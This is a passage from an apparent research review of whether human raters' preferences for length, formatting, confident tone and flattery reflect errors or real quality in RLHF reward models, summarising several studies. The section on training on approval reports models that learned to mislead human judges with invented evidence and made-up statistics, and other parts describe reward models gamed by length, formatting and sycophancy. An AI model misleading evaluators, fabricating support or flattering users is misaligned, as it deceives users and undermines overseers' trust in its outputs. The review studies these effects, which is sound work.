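Diagnostic tests in medicine pose the same difficulty. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, examine tests for schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. If an uninfected person has another condition that triggers two tests based on similar biology, both give false positives, and an analyst who assumes their errors are independent will overestimate how accurate the tests are. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* adds that the analyst needs to know which tests depend on each other, ideally from an understanding of how they work. The test results alone are often a poor guide. Koukounari and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which two common forms of dependence were typically very hard to tell apart with ten tests or fewer, and Bharadwaj and colleagues had only three votes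 per pair.

### What behaviour alone can show

The same difficulty arises outside voting. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation and wants to infer the person's goals. They model the person as a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns that reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality, habits and biases.

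Under their first theorem, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward. A rater who always picks the longer answer might value length, might be indifferent and pick it from habit, or might prefer brevity and choose badly every time. Further observation can't show which explanation is right, because the observer can already predict every choice.

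Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together, and they find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and behaves this way regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly.
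- The person wants the opposite and fails every time.

Each requires little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic account also has to include how large each bias is and when it operates. In one cited experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

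The second explanation in the list resembles what developers assume when they treat a reward model's scores as a measure of quality. Under this explanation, every bias counts as a value, so someone who prefers simple explanations would tend to favour it.

The result has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that realistic accounts are complex, though they give supporting examples, and their simplicity results assume a reasonable choice of programming language. They also note that people constantly judge one another's mistakes and often agree, so people must share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions because observation alone can't supply them, and they hope a few will be enough.

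Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion in a post about what he calls the easy goal inference problem. The task is to find any reasonable approximation of what a person wants. He calls it easy because the observer gets unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations, but he still considers the problem wide open.

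Christiano's argument answers the defence of raters that appeals to the training loss, which favours whatever predicts their votes most accurately. He agrees that accuracy is the right standard for imitating people, but a perfectly accurate model of human behaviour also reproduces their mistakes. To do better than the people it learns from, a system needs an error model, an account of which choices were mistakes. Christiano calls the error model "the main affair", and accuracy provides no way to judge it.

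He makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave more or less rationally and a simple description of their errors is roughly right. Some comparisons of chatbot answers may be like that. If someone asks for a recipe and both answers are correct, it is hard to call the reader's choice a mistake. But a reader choosing between two confident answers about a drug interaction could pick the wrong one.

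### Assumptions that separate value from bias

The best reply to these arguments is that nobody has to start from nothing. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, set out assumptions that escape the impossibility result. They wrote about people carrying out tasks, but each assumption has a counterpart for raters:

| Assumption | Counterpart for raters | What it achieves |
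|---|---|---|
| People plan in the same way across similar tasks | The bias $b$ is the same for similar questions | Not enough alone, since a person who pursues a goal perfectly looks the same as one who pursues its opposite and always fails |
| People are close to optimal | $b$ is small | Rules out absurd explanations |
| The observer knows what people want in some tasks | $\Delta q$ is known for some pairs | Allows the observer to measure $b$ and correct for it elsewhere |

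Near-optimality is the least useful of the three assumptions against a mild shared bias. It rules out raters who systematically choose the worse answer, but it also implies that most of a 60% preference for lists reflects the value of lists. The view that raters' shared preferences are not biases is a strong form of this assumption, with $b$ set to zero.

Other assumptions require no outside labels. Suppose three raters compare pairs of answers in which the version with a list is either better or worse, and their errors are independent within each of these two groups. The Dawid-Skene method might then find that a rater picks the list 92% of the time when it is better and 17% when it is worse. These rates imply a quality gap of 2 points and a bias of 0.4 if the gap is the same size in both directions, but no bias if the gap is 2.4 points when the list is better and 1.6 when it is worse. The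 bias estimate therefore depends on an assumption about quality that can't be tested using the votes.

Knowing the quality of both versions removes that ambiguity. If an outside check shows that they are equally good and raters still choose the list 60% of the time, then $b$ is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.4. The 95% interval for $b$ is about 0 to 0.8 with 100 independent votes on such pairs, and roughly 0.3 to 0.5 with 1,000. A developer could then subtract the estimate from the reward model's preference for lists and treat the remainder as the real value of lists.

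For medical tests, Koukounari and colleagues similarly recommend running a definitive test on some patients and using the results to correct the estimates for everyone. They describe a Zambian study of 89 people in which the standard microscope test found 45 infected, while 79 had detectable parasite DNA. They found such partial checks necessary where the disease is rare.

*Reward Bias Substitution* likewise lists things that can separate spurious features from relevant ones, including correct labels from outside the preference data, interventions, and assumptions about what stays constant from one set of answers to another. One intervention would be to give the same raters more time and a search engine. If they then stopped preferring assertive answers, it would be hard to argue that assertiveness had been helping them. This argument still assumes that the extra time and the search engine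 changed the raters' mistakes and not their tastes.

In practice, the reply has had mixed success. Shah and colleagues tested their methods on simulated agents that moved around a grid and had built-in biases, such as short-sightedness and overconfidence. Learning the bias from data could work better than assuming the wrong one. However, learning it required a neural network that planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and the lost accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, even when they knew the true rewards for some tasks. Fitting a single number such as $b$ is much easier, so the result is weak evidence about whether a correction for list formatting would work.

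Their warning about the shared planner applies more directly. They call it a strong assumption that the planner is the same across tasks, because people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. A developer who measures $b$ on questions with known answers and applies it to other questions makes the same assumption. Raters can often check a sum or a date, but when they compare two pieces of legal advice, they may have little to go on except tone and formatting. The measured bias could then be much too small for the legal questions.

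## Do raters miss factual errors in assertive answers?

The argument against taking raters as the standard assumes that they make mistakes. Factual errors are a good test of that assumption, because few people would defend preferring an answer once they knew it was false. If raters catch most errors, their preference for assertive wording is largely a matter of taste. But if they miss most errors, and miss more of them in answers that sound certain, a reward model trained on their choices will score confident, wrong answers highly.

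### How much a factual error lowers a quality score

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, ran two studies on this. For the first, they collected 900 texts: news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were human-written originals. One group of raters from Prolific checked each text for ten types of error:

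- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
- acting outside a chatbot's role
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring the requested format
- irrelevance
- factual error
- misrepresenting material in the request, which the researchers call inconsistency
- self-contradiction

A separate group, who never saw this list, scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Hosking and colleagues then estimated how far each type of error lowered the score:

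$$\text{score} \approx w_0 - \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k e_k$$

Here $e_k$ records whether raters found error $k$ in the text, and $w_k$ is the expected drop in the score if they did. The researchers used lasso regression, which sets very small weights to exactly zero.

Six of the ten weights were above zero. Refusals lowered the score most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less. The other four types each occurred in fewer than 1% of texts, so the result doesn't mean, for example, that raters tolerate harmful answers.

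The people who scored the texts may have missed the factual errors, or noticed them and not minded. A second group checked for errors and also gave overall scores, and their scores followed almost every type of error more closely than the first group's did. This suggests that many in the first group missed the errors. Looking for mistakes seems to have changed the second group's opinion of a text, although some of the difference would arise anyway, because a rater's impression of a text affects both their error marks and their score.

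As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues also showed raters some answers that a model had written for a completely different request. Raters scored the mismatched answer below the other one in the pair more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading. But they also marked mismatched answers as factually wrong more often, even though the instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that people form a quick impression of an answer and then find errors to match. If so, a good first impression could also lead raters to miss errors.

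### Cautious and assertive versions

In the second study, Hosking and colleagues gave five language models instructions about style. One instruction was to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Two more were to use simple or complex language, and a baseline had no style instruction. Raters saw the 1,500 answers but not the instructions. Because the instructions might also change how often the models were wrong, the three authors checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

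The table shows the share of answers in which raters and authors found each type of error, leaving out refusals:

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, raters | Factual errors, authors | Inconsistency, raters | Inconsistency, authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
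| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

In the assertive answers, raters reported fewer than one factual error for every ten that the authors found. In the cautious answers, they reported more than half as many as the authors did. Raters therefore reported about three times as many factual errors in the cautious answers as in the assertive ones, although the authors found only half as many in the cautious answers. Complex language had no comparable effect on raters, who reported factual errors at a rate between 4% and 5% regardless of complexity.

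Raters had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but few can have had time. They earned 60 pence per pair and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time they had to read the request and two answers, and check each answer for seven types of error.

How the researchers combined votes may also make individual raters look worse than they were. In the first study, they took the most common verdict among four raters and averaged ties. If the second study used the same rule, and each rater independently spotted 30% of errors, the measured detection rate would be only about 22%.

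The authors' percentages come from small samples and match 14 errors in 57 assertive answers, 6 in 48 cautious ones and 12 in 59 with no style instruction. On those counts, the gap between the error rates found by the authors and by the raters was about 17 percentage points wider for assertive answers than for cautious ones, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 32. It was only 6 points wider for assertive answers than for those with no style instruction, and the interval for that difference easily includes zero. Raters already missed most of the errors in the models' ordinary style. The study is therefore better evidence that a cautious tone makes raters warier than that extra assertiveness makes them miss more errors.

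The instructions also changed more than tone. Models told to be cautious refused 24% of requests, compared with 3.5% at baseline. Their remaining answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Raters may also have marked some of these answers as false just because the model expressed doubt, so the 7.1% could include false alarms.

Hosking and colleagues had proposed the hypothesis themselves, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. They may also have missed errors. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) describes a re-check of 500 summaries that an earlier dataset had labelled factually consistent. A language model proposed possible errors, and the researchers who reviewed them found inconsistencies in 128 of the summaries. If Hosking and colleagues overlooked errors in the same way, raters missed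 even more than the table suggests.

A third group of raters judged how assertive each answer was. Their ratings correlated with the overall quality scores at 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. Hosking and colleagues note that it is unclear which causes which, since a good answer may seem more assertive because it is good. Refusals could also inflate the correlation, because they are both hesitant and unhelpful.

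The researchers also offer evidence they call preliminary. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. The models differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that RLHF caused the difference.

### The same answer with a different statement of confidence

A cleaner test would keep the answer fixed and vary only the stated confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They recruited 301 people through Prolific and had each of them read a model's explanations for 40 answers and estimate the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

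In the first experiment, participants saw the models' default explanations. Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and counting how often the right one got the higher estimate. Guessing would give 50%. The result was about 59% to 60% for participants' estimates and about 75% to 78% for the probabilities that the models assigned internally to their own answers, which users don't normally see.

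In the second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of whether the answer was right. The researchers also varied the length, and the shortest versions contained only the answer and the statement of confidence. For all three models, participants' estimates of how likely the answer was to be right rose strongly with each step in stated confidence. Longer explanations also raised trust, but they did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants did this at a rate of 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference the researchers attribute to chance.

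Participants had little other information to judge by. In the multiple-choice experiments, they also gave their own answers, and 82% of the time they chose the one the model had explained. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

This design largely removes the problem of cautious answers making fewer claims, so it provides stronger evidence than Hosking and colleagues' that stated confidence affects trust. But it also shows that trusting a confident tone can be reasonable when the tone is related to accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues calculated that if participants had seen "I am sure" only when the model's internal probability was high, and "I am not sure" only when it was low, they would have distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than they did with the default explanations. A reward model that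 rewards confidence in every answer would encourage a language model to sound sure all the time, and readers could no longer use its tone to judge accuracy.

Two other recent studies are consistent with this, though they add less evidence. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a small study of how people use ChatGPT, in which participants' final answers agreed with the chatbot's wrong answer in 9 of 13 cases. Participants had treated its explanations as important for judging its reliability. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their own decisions after receiving an AI system's advice. On a seven-point scale, their confidence averaged about 5.9 when the system's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. It differed by only about 0.14 points between correct and incorrect advice.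 Some of the effect of certainty may be due to easier questions, since it also appeared in the group that got no explanation.

### Errors that should be easy to spot

People might also notice errors and still prefer the answer for other reasons. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested this with deliberately flawed answers. They had GPT-4 write 12 kinds of answer to each of 40 general questions. Some were correct, some contained minor or major factual errors, and some were factually correct but had spelling or grammar mistakes. Each kind came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. The researchers reviewed the answers and edited them where GPT-4 had not followed instructions.

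The major errors were not subtle. In the paper's example, the answer on coping with stress recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

The crowd were 377 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who compared 5,280 pairs. The 20 "experts" held master's degrees from English-speaking countries but were not specialists in the questions' subjects. They followed the same instructions and spent about two minutes on each of 200 pairs. Two language models, GPT-4 and Claude-1, also judged the answers.

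Wu and Aji summarise the choices with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which players start at a common rating, here 1000. If one kind of answer is rated $G$ points above another, the system expects it to win a share of comparisons equal to

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-G/400}}$$

with a tie counting as half a win. The ratings for the longer answers, and for short correct ones, were:

| Kind of answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
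|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Correct, with bad grammar | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| Correct but short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |

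The crowd rated answers with several major errors above correct answers of half the length, and about level with correct answers in bad grammar. The 66-point gap between a correct answer and one with major errors means the correct one would win only about 59% of the time. For the experts, the gap was 270 points, which means the correct answer would win about 83% of the time. They rated answers with major errors well below short answers and answers in bad grammar, but rated answers with a single minor error about as highly as answers with none. Each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons, so differences of a few dozen points in the experts' column could be due to chance.

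The crowd's first-round ratings don't show whether raters missed the errors or cared more about length. Wu and Aji therefore ran another round in which people judged accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. When judging accuracy alone, the crowd gave short correct answers 963 points and short answers with several major errors 955. With that gap, a rater would choose the correct answer 51% of the time, so most of these raters had apparently not noticed the errors or had not thought about them. In the first round, the crowd preferred long correct answers to short correct ones by 121 points, so they weren't clicking at random.

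Wu and Aji's study shows that crowd raters can miss absurd claims in ordinary prose, and that experts given the same instructions catch many more. The experts differed from the crowd in education and probably in motivation, and we can't tell which of these helped. The study also can't show that tone hid the errors, because Wu and Aji didn't vary how assertive the answers were.

### Does training on approval make errors harder to spot?

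If raters miss errors, a language model trained to win their approval might produce errors that they miss more often. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. In the first, a language model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Readers recruited on Upwork, a freelancing website, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the second, a model wrote a program, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

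These 45 people were more capable and better motivated than typical crowdworkers. They first practised on examples, had their skill checked, and earned a bonus for correct judgments. Wen and colleagues compared their judgments of the models' answers before and after reinforcement learning. For the reading task, the training used one reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and another on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, the reward was whether the program passed the two easiest tests, which mimicked the checks people had made in a pilot study.

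| Task and reward | Rise in approval | People's error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely increased how often the models' answers were correct, but people approved them more often. The last column counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. People made more mistakes on the trained models' outputs even though they spent at least as long on them. Wen and colleagues found that the trained reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and supported them with more convincing invented evidence. In one case, it made up statistics, and a reader cited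 them as a reason to agree.

Other researchers later examined the code and found that the training set-up made this outcome much more likely. The language model saw only the first 482 tokens (pieces of words) of passages that averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that nearly nine in ten of the shortened passages were not enough to settle the question. The reward models did not see the passages at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it. In the programming task, roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut off.

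The critics first reproduced the original training result with the Chatbot Arena reward. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Training now raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended on the older model or its prompt as well as on the missing text. The critics used no human judges and did not rerun the other two set-ups.

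The original team replied that it had deliberately limited the reward model's information to represent real judges, who don't have time to check a long document against every answer. The team also said that training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that it had never instructed the model to deceive or explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

That defence has some force, since a reader with three minutes for about 3,750 words can't check much either. But the readers could at least look for a quotation in the passage, which the reward model couldn't do. The paper also presents the set-up as a standard RLHF pipeline without mentioning these restrictions. The rises in the table are good evidence of what can happen when the reward can't depend on the truth, but weak evidence about training where it can.

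The criticism doesn't apply to the figures from before the training. Experienced readers with a financial incentive to be right still accepted 41% to 47% of the wrong answers, and students who could run the code accepted about 30% of the faulty programs. These error rates are high for people who knew their whole task was to check whether the answer was correct.

### Trained raters and current models

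These experiments give strong evidence that people working quickly miss many factual errors. Many were missed both by Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, who had to look for several types of error at once, and by Wen and colleagues' experienced judges, who were looking for one thing. The experiments provide much less evidence about professional raters who have an hour, a search engine and feedback on their past mistakes. Hosking and colleagues expect a trained and well-paid pool to help, and the gap between Wu and Aji's crowd and their graduates supports that, but neither team tested raters of this kind.

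The evidence that stated confidence increases trust is fairly strong because Steyvers and colleagues controlled the wording in their experiments. There is less evidence that assertive prose hides errors from people who are actively checking facts. That claim rests mainly on a comparison by Hosking and colleagues, in which the cautious answers also differed in length and content. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with current chatbots.

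Hosking and colleagues tested models from 2023, which made factual errors in about a fifth of their answers under the baseline condition. That rate does not carry over to newer models, which probably make fewer errors on such simple requests, so fewer preference labels would be at risk. But the remaining errors may be harder to find, since the obvious ones are the easiest for developers to remove, and raters could therefore catch a smaller share of them.

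These experiments also leave out the choice that matters most for a reward model's training data, between a cautious answer that is correct and an assertive one that is wrong. A simple calculation shows how missed errors could affect it. Let $d$ be the chance that a rater notices the error, and suppose that a rater who notices always rejects the wrong answer. Let $a$ be the chance that a rater who doesn't notice prefers the assertive wording. The wrong answer then wins with probability

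$$P(\text{wrong answer chosen}) = (1-d)\,a$$

Suppose raters choose an assertive but wrong answer over a correct one 60% of the time when they miss the error, and never when they catch it. If they catch half of the errors, the wrong answer gets 30% of the votes, and a reward model trained on these labels would score the correct answer higher. If they catch one error in ten, which is about the highest rate consistent with the assertive answers in Hosking and colleagues' table, the wrong answer gets 54% of the votes. The reward model would score it higher, even though the raters' preference for assertive wording is the same in both cases.

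## When raters prefer length, formatting and flattery: error or real benefit?

A rater who misses a false claim has made a mistake, but one who picks the longer of two accurate answers may have a good reason. The extra text might explain a step the short answer skipped, or it might only look thorough. The same doubt applies to lists, bold type and answers that take the user's side, since the user may be right. To tell a mistake from a benefit, researchers have to separate the feature from whatever usually comes with it, or find out how the answers affect the people who use them.

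### Length

Raters do prefer longer answers, but only mildly. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) calculated how often someone could guess the preferred answer by always picking the longer one. In WebGPT, a set of about 19,600 comparisons in which people judged long answers to open questions, the guess is right 55.7% of the time. If length were the only difference between the answers, that rate would correspond to a gap of about 0.23 points under the Bradley-Terry formula. The guess is right 59.6% of the time for technical answers from Stack Exchange, where readers' upvotes decide the winner. The highest rate, 63.1%, is for RLCD, a set of conversations in which a language model wrote one answer in each pair to be good and the other to be bad, and nobody compared them.

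Training on this mild preference produced much longer answers. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on each dataset and used it in reinforcement learning. With the WebGPT reward model, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. To measure how much of the higher reward came from length, they grouped answers into 20-token length bands and compared scores before and after training within each band. The average score rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 within bands, so about 98% of the improvement came from longer answers. The figure was about 73% for RLCD and 47% for Stack Exchange, where answers were already close to the length limit before training.

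They then dropped the reward model and rewarded only length:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $L$ is a target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT. OpenAI models, used in place of human judges, preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% when the real reward model was used.

Another result doesn't fit the explanation that the judges liked length too. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the original model, those answers averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. Answers from length-only training won more often, even though they were shorter, at 118 tokens. The researchers suspect that the penalty for straying from the original model ruled out repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. If so, a reward for length can produce some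 useful content by accident.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate added information from added words. They divided an answer's quality into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length, and information mass, which usually grows with length. They estimated information mass with a form of entropy that stays the same when text repeats itself.

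Most of the tests used GPT-4 as both writer and judge. An answer pasted three times lost to the ordinary answer more often than it won. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost, while answers written to be comprehensive won. Against ordinary answers averaging 364 words, answers of about 710 words won 71% of the time, but answers of about 910 words won only 67%.

Hu and colleagues also asked 25 people who worked in the technology industry and knew language models well. These judges compared GPT-4's concise and detailed answers first with its ordinary answers, and then with answers from the same 200-word band:

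| GPT-4's instruction | Wins against ordinary answers | Wins against answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% |

Matching the lengths removed about half of each gap from 50%. Some of the remaining half may still be due to length, because a 60-word answer and a 190-word answer fall in the same band. The half that disappeared could reflect less padding or less information, since a shorter comparison answer has less room for both. When Llama 3 and Qwen wrote the concise answers, matching made almost no difference. Those answers won less than 10% of the time either way, probably in part because they were still competing with GPT-4's.

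Votes from real users give a more direct comparison. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) took 5,240 votes from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4 Turbo rate both answers in each pair on properties such as friendliness, clarity and richness of information. They measured length by word count. They fitted a regression that estimates how often an answer wins if it does better on one property and ties on the other 28. When users asked for advice, rich information and length were both among the three properties they liked most. These users therefore seemed to favor longer answers even when the information was equally rich. However, GPT-4 Turbo rated information on a scale from 0 to 3, so two answers with the same rating could still differ in how much they told the reader.

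The experiments by Wu and Aji and by Steyvers and colleagues support the view that preferring longer answers is an error, since people voted for or trusted these answers more than their accuracy justified. Added detail can also be false. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes a "concreteness bias" in LLM evaluators, which favor figures, citations and technical terms whether or not they are correct. A measure like information mass would count an invented statistic as information.

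The best evidence that longer answers offer a real benefit is that Bharadwaj's raters rejected answers lengthened on instruction about two-thirds of the time. Raters who liked length for its own sake would have preferred them. The long answers that win in ordinary preference data therefore probably contain something those rewrites lacked. Penalising length can also do harm. In an experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution*, a language model trained on repaired reward scores wrote shorter answers but became overconfident, and its accuracy fell on open trivia questions, though not on multiple-choice questions.

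For a given set of questions, researchers could determine whether raters prefer long answers for their information or their length by cutting each long answer in two ways. One version would lose only repetition and digressions, and the other would lose the same number of words of relevant, accurate information. Raters who value information should prefer the first version to the second. If raters prefer the uncut answer to the first version, they are rewarding length itself.

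### Formatting

The human preference for formatting is harder to measure, because well-formatted answers tend to be longer. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) examined about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena and found that people tended to choose answers with bold type, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. Some differences were small. Exclamation marks appeared in 18.5% of chosen answers and 15.8% of rejected ones. But the chosen answers were also about 20% longer on average, so people may not have chosen them for their formatting. In other datasets, GPT-4 generally showed the same preferences more strongly, and it also favored answers with emojis and links, which people did not.

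Zhang and colleagues then removed one kind of formatting at a time from model-written answers, producing 200 pairs for each kind. Only models judged these pairs. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold type 89.5% of the time and the version with a list about 76% of the time. ArmoRM, the reward model that supplied most of the labels in the Skywork collection, preferred bold type 98% of the time but lists only 50.5% of the time, which is close to chance. Lists may therefore have won in the Skywork data because of the bold type, length or better content that came with them.

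LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, tried to separate these influences statistically. The site ranks chatbots with a Bradley-Terry model that gives each one a strength, $\beta$. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the model gained an extra term for each style feature:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_s \gamma_s z_s\Big)$$

Here $z_s$ is the difference between the two answers in feature $s$, and $\gamma_s$ is the weight of that difference. LMSYS used four features: length and the numbers of lists, headers and bold elements. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two answers' values by the sum of those values, then normalised the result. Before normalisation, a 20-token gap gives a difference of 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

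Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249. If a unit of $z_s$ is one standard deviation, as normalising usually implies, an answer one unit longer would win about 56% of the time against one from an equally strong chatbot. The weight for lists was 0.031, which gives a win rate of 50.8%. It rose to 0.111 when LMSYS left length out of the regression, so most of the apparent preference for lists was associated with length. By contrast, Bharadwaj's raters chose the list in nearly nine pairs out of ten, perhaps because formatting matters most when little else separates two answers.

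Some chatbots' rankings changed considerably:

| Chatbot | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The regression removes the influence of style whether or not style made the answers better, so the last column does not necessarily show the chatbots' true order. Suppose one chatbot beats another 60% of the time and its answers are typically one unit longer. The 60% corresponds to a gap of 0.405 points, and subtracting 0.249 for length leaves 0.156, or a win rate of 54%. The adjusted figure is 54% whether users were impressed by padding or valued a useful explanation.

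LMSYS gives the example of a chatbot that writes out its reasoning step by step, which may make its answers both longer and more often correct. The regression has no term for correctness, so its weight for length includes part of the effect of correctness. Style control then lowers the chatbot's ranking for reasoning that helped its users. LMSYS calls its analysis observational and says it wants to run randomised trials. Style control does answer the narrower question of how the chatbots would compare if their answers looked alike.

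Readers have good reasons to like formatting, which can make instructions easier to follow and help them skip what they don't need. But it can also make thin content look organised, and a list can leave out the connections between points that an argument depends on. Zhang and colleagues found cases in which bold type and similar formatting led GPT-4 to choose the answer with worse content. These were individual examples with a model as the judge, so they don't show how often people make the same mistake.

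Even a justified preference can cause trouble in training. Zhang and colleagues took a training set of 71,600 pairs and added roughly 500 more, or 0.7% of the data, in which the formatted answer always won. The reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%, and its preference for bold type from 57.5% to 88%. Language models trained with such reward models used more of the favored formatting, especially when they kept generating new answers for scoring during training. The researchers point out that adding formatting is easier for a language model than improving content.

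To test whether lists help, an experiment could give some readers a list and others the same content in prose, then measure how quickly and accurately they find a fact or finish a task. It should cover several kinds of question, because the benefit probably varies. If raters like lists as much in a letter of condolence as in a recipe, they are probably not judging usefulness.

### Flattery

Flattery includes both praising users and agreeing with them. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identify five ways researchers measure sycophancy and find it hard to distinguish from related concepts. They also point out that current research does not check how people perceive the answers. A reply that a researcher labels sycophantic might seem merely polite to the user.

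People seem to like agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed existing preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Li and colleagues found the same in the 388 Chatbot Arena conversations in which users expressed a subjective opinion. Those users liked support for their opinion most, ahead of rich information and good formatting. In casual conversation and discussions of values, correcting the user's mistakes was among the three properties users liked least.

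Raters also like warmth, which is easier to separate from the facts. Arena's *Sentiment Control* adds emojis and tone to the regression used for style control, and uses a Google model to classify each chatbot's tone. In the raw votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, and Claude 3.7 rose. But very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena suggests that many of these came from requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants an insult. So raters can prefer an emotional answer because it does what the user asked. These comparisons are also observational, so cheerful answers may win because they are better in other ways.

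Raters do not always prefer flattery. Bharadwaj's raters chose the more flattering version only about half the time, perhaps because they were reading someone else's opinion rather than defending their own. If so, crowdworkers who label other people's conversations could underestimate how much flattery appeals to users.

Some of this preference is reasonable. Encouragement can help a nervous beginner, and agreement is correct when the user is correct. If users are right about 80% of their claims, a chatbot that always agrees with them will be right 80% of the time, and preference data will show a real association between agreement and quality. The chatbot will be wrong the other 20% of the time, when users most need an independent answer.

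Sharma and colleagues had people and preference models choose between well-written sycophantic answers and correct ones. Both chose the sycophantic answer in "a non-negligible fraction" of cases. These choices are hard to defend as a matter of taste, unless the person wanted comfort more than information.

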